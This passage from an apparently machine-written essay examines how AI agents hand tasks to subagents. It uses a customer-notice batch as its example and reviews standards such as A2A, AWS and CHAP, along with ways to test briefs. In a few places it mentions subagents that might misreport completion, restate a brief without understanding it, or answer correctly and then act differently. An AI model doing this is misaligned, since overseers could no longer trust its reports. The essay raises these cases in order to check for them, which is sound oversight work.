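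> The job is not finished. I sent 154 notices, none of them to accounts marked "legacy". The mailing service confirmed delivery of 151. The other three bounced, and I have not tried to find new addresses. My first attempt to send failed because the service accepts at most 100 addresses at a time. I checked the outbox, saw that no notices had gone out, and sent them in two groups. I merged 17 pairs of duplicates. One more pair shares an email address but has different names, so I changed neither record. I saved 41 notices as drafts: 30 for legacy accounts, nine for accounts with no type, and two for the pair with different names. I still don't know whether the nine accounts are legacy, which name is right for the mismatched pair, or how to reach the three customers whose notices bounced. The delivery receipts are in logs/batch_b_mail.csv, and my full log is in logs/batch_b.txt.

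The first sentence keeps the orchestrator from telling the user that everything is done. The orchestrator can also compare the 154 addresses with the list of legacy accounts, so it doesn't have to take the subagent's word that none received a notice.

### What current standards carry

Standards for messages between agents mostly cover delivery. *PCM* (2026) notes that A2A and MCP have standardised how agents' messages are framed, addressed and transported. A2A also lets agents exchange text, files and structured data, and gives each task a state, such as submitted, working, input required, completed, failed or rejected. The "input required" state gives a subagent a standard way to pause and ask a question. But "working" shows only that the receiving agent has started, and that agent could be working on the wrong batch.

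Agent toolkits and guidance come closer to describing the contents of a handoff. OpenAI's handoff function lets a developer add structured details, such as the reason for the handoff, to the conversation it passes on. Inkeep's *Handoff Protocol and Procedural Patterns* offers a template for briefs. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* recommends a package with a fixed format and a version number, so that the receiving agent can reject a malformed one. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes rules for people and agents who share a workspace.

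| Standard or toolkit | Steps it supports | What it leaves to free text |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Questions, reports of failure, attached files | Labels, assumptions, restrictions, the finishing test |
| OpenAI's handoffs | The original request and the record, through the conversation history | Which earlier instructions still apply, and what the new agent understood |
| Inkeep | Objective, reason, scope, target files | Definitions, and the four fields of a restriction |
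| AWS | Task description, completed work, stored memory, reason for the handoff, escalation to a person | The content of each field, including any restriction |
| CHAP | Status, next action, blockers, policy constraints, acceptance, questions | Definitions, assumptions, and whether the person or agent that accepted understood |

A handoff could meet AWS's format with the task description "Finish batch B the same way", because software can check whether a field is filled in but not whether a new reader would understand it. AWS does advise teams to measure how complete the transferred context is. It also distinguishes escalating a task because it needs another agent's abilities from escalating a decision to a person because the stakes are high, confidence is low or the agent has run out of retries.

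CHAP supports more of the protocol than the others. If a customer has two orders and asks to cancel one, an agent using CHAP can ask which one is meant, offer a set of answers, and name a default in case nobody replies in time. The default has to be safe. For the subagent, a good default would be to hold the nine notices rather than send them.

None of these systems checks understanding, and the same seems to be true when agents hand work to people. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at three customer service products and found no evidence that any of them tests whether the person taking over has understood. Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce pass on the conversation, and Intercom Fin can add an AI-written summary.

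### How to test a handoff

A developer can start with a cold reader, a model that sees only what the subagent will see. Jiang and colleagues' reader model can serve as one. It will catch "batch B", but people still failed 26% of the replies in which it found no gaps, compared with 94% of those in which it found two or more.

A cold reader can't tell when a note leaves out a restriction, so someone who has the full record has to write the questions that check for omissions. Liu graded notes this way, by having a model that saw only the note answer a multiple-choice question about each rule, with "the note does not say" as one option. Two such models agreed on 91% of 1,591 judgements. For batch B, the questions would include who may approve a notice to a legacy account and what to do until that person approves it.

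The next test checks both whether the brief preserves the restrictions and whether the subagent follows them, since a cautious subagent can act correctly even when the brief is damaged. A separate model judges the brief, and the developer then runs the subagent and checks the outbox. The test batch must contain a legacy account, or the subagent will have no chance to make the mistake. Even after 30 runs with no violations, the true failure rate could be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

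The developer can test whether a sentence matters by replaying the handoff from a saved copy of the system. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) did this with summaries that agents had written for their successors. The researchers restored everything to the moment of compaction and ran the successor four times with each version of the summary. In the main comparison, they replaced a suspect sentence with harmless filler of about the same length, to avoid shortening the summary. In another version, they edited an unrelated sentence as a control. Their main planned test found no clear effect, so a sentence that looks dangerous may not change what the successor does.

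The last test compares the subagent's progress with that of an agent that kept its whole context. It also needs a third agent that receives nothing, to show how much of the job is possible without a handoff. If M is the score with the whole context, R the score with the handoff and S the score with nothing, the share of the benefit that the handoff lost is

(M − R) / (M − S).

For gpt-6.1-sol in Liu's worlds, this was (4.41 − 3.77) / (4.41 − 1.96), or 26%. The score should give partial credit, because weak agents seldom finish even with a good handoff, and a pass rate would not show the difference the handoff makes. For batch B, the developer could count correctly merged records and correctly sent notices. Forbidden notices need a separate count, because a high average could hide one.

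### Objections

A long brief can distract the reader, and fuller tool descriptions sometimes make agents take more steps or do worse. But in KC and Budathoki's experiment, structured notes added only about 2,800 characters to the successor's first prompt. The better way to limit distraction is to leave out whatever the reader doesn't need. UT Austin contrasts "Be thorough" with a longer request that gives the subagent less to do: at most five claims, each with its source, from no more than three sources.

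Another fair objection is that a subagent can repeat a brief without understanding it. Two of Hernandez and Wilson's agents, for example, wrongly agreed that their grids matched. Free conversation doesn't guarantee understanding either. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, had pairs match the same 12 pictures of baskets over four rounds. Accuracy rose by an average of four percentage points per round for pairs of people but fell by about five for pairs of GPT-5.2 agents, even though the agents could exchange unlimited messages. The agents ran with reasoning turned off, which may have lowered their accuracy.

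A restatement is harder to fake when it has to include something that is not in the brief. The subagent in the batch B example had to count the people it would write to, which it could do only by applying the rules to the records. The orchestrator could also ask what the subagent would do with a particular legacy account or, in a separate call, have it choose between two similar versions of the task. A subagent can still give the right answer and then act differently, so the outbox needs checking too.

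The third objection is that stronger models will make the protocol unnecessary. This may be true of some steps. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed replies contained a coined label, so a writer that good may not need to be told to define its labels. A stronger reader will probably also guess better and ask more useful questions.

Other steps supply information that a reader can't work out, however capable it is. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) tested whether personal agents could distinguish what a user had agreed to from what someone had only proposed. Marking the status of each proposal generally helped, beyond the gain from turning on a model's reasoning. But with one memory system, 47% of the errors occurred when the agent chose an action, although the evidence it needed was still available. Better models may well reduce such errors, but someone will still need to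 tell them that the user has not approved notices to legacy accounts.
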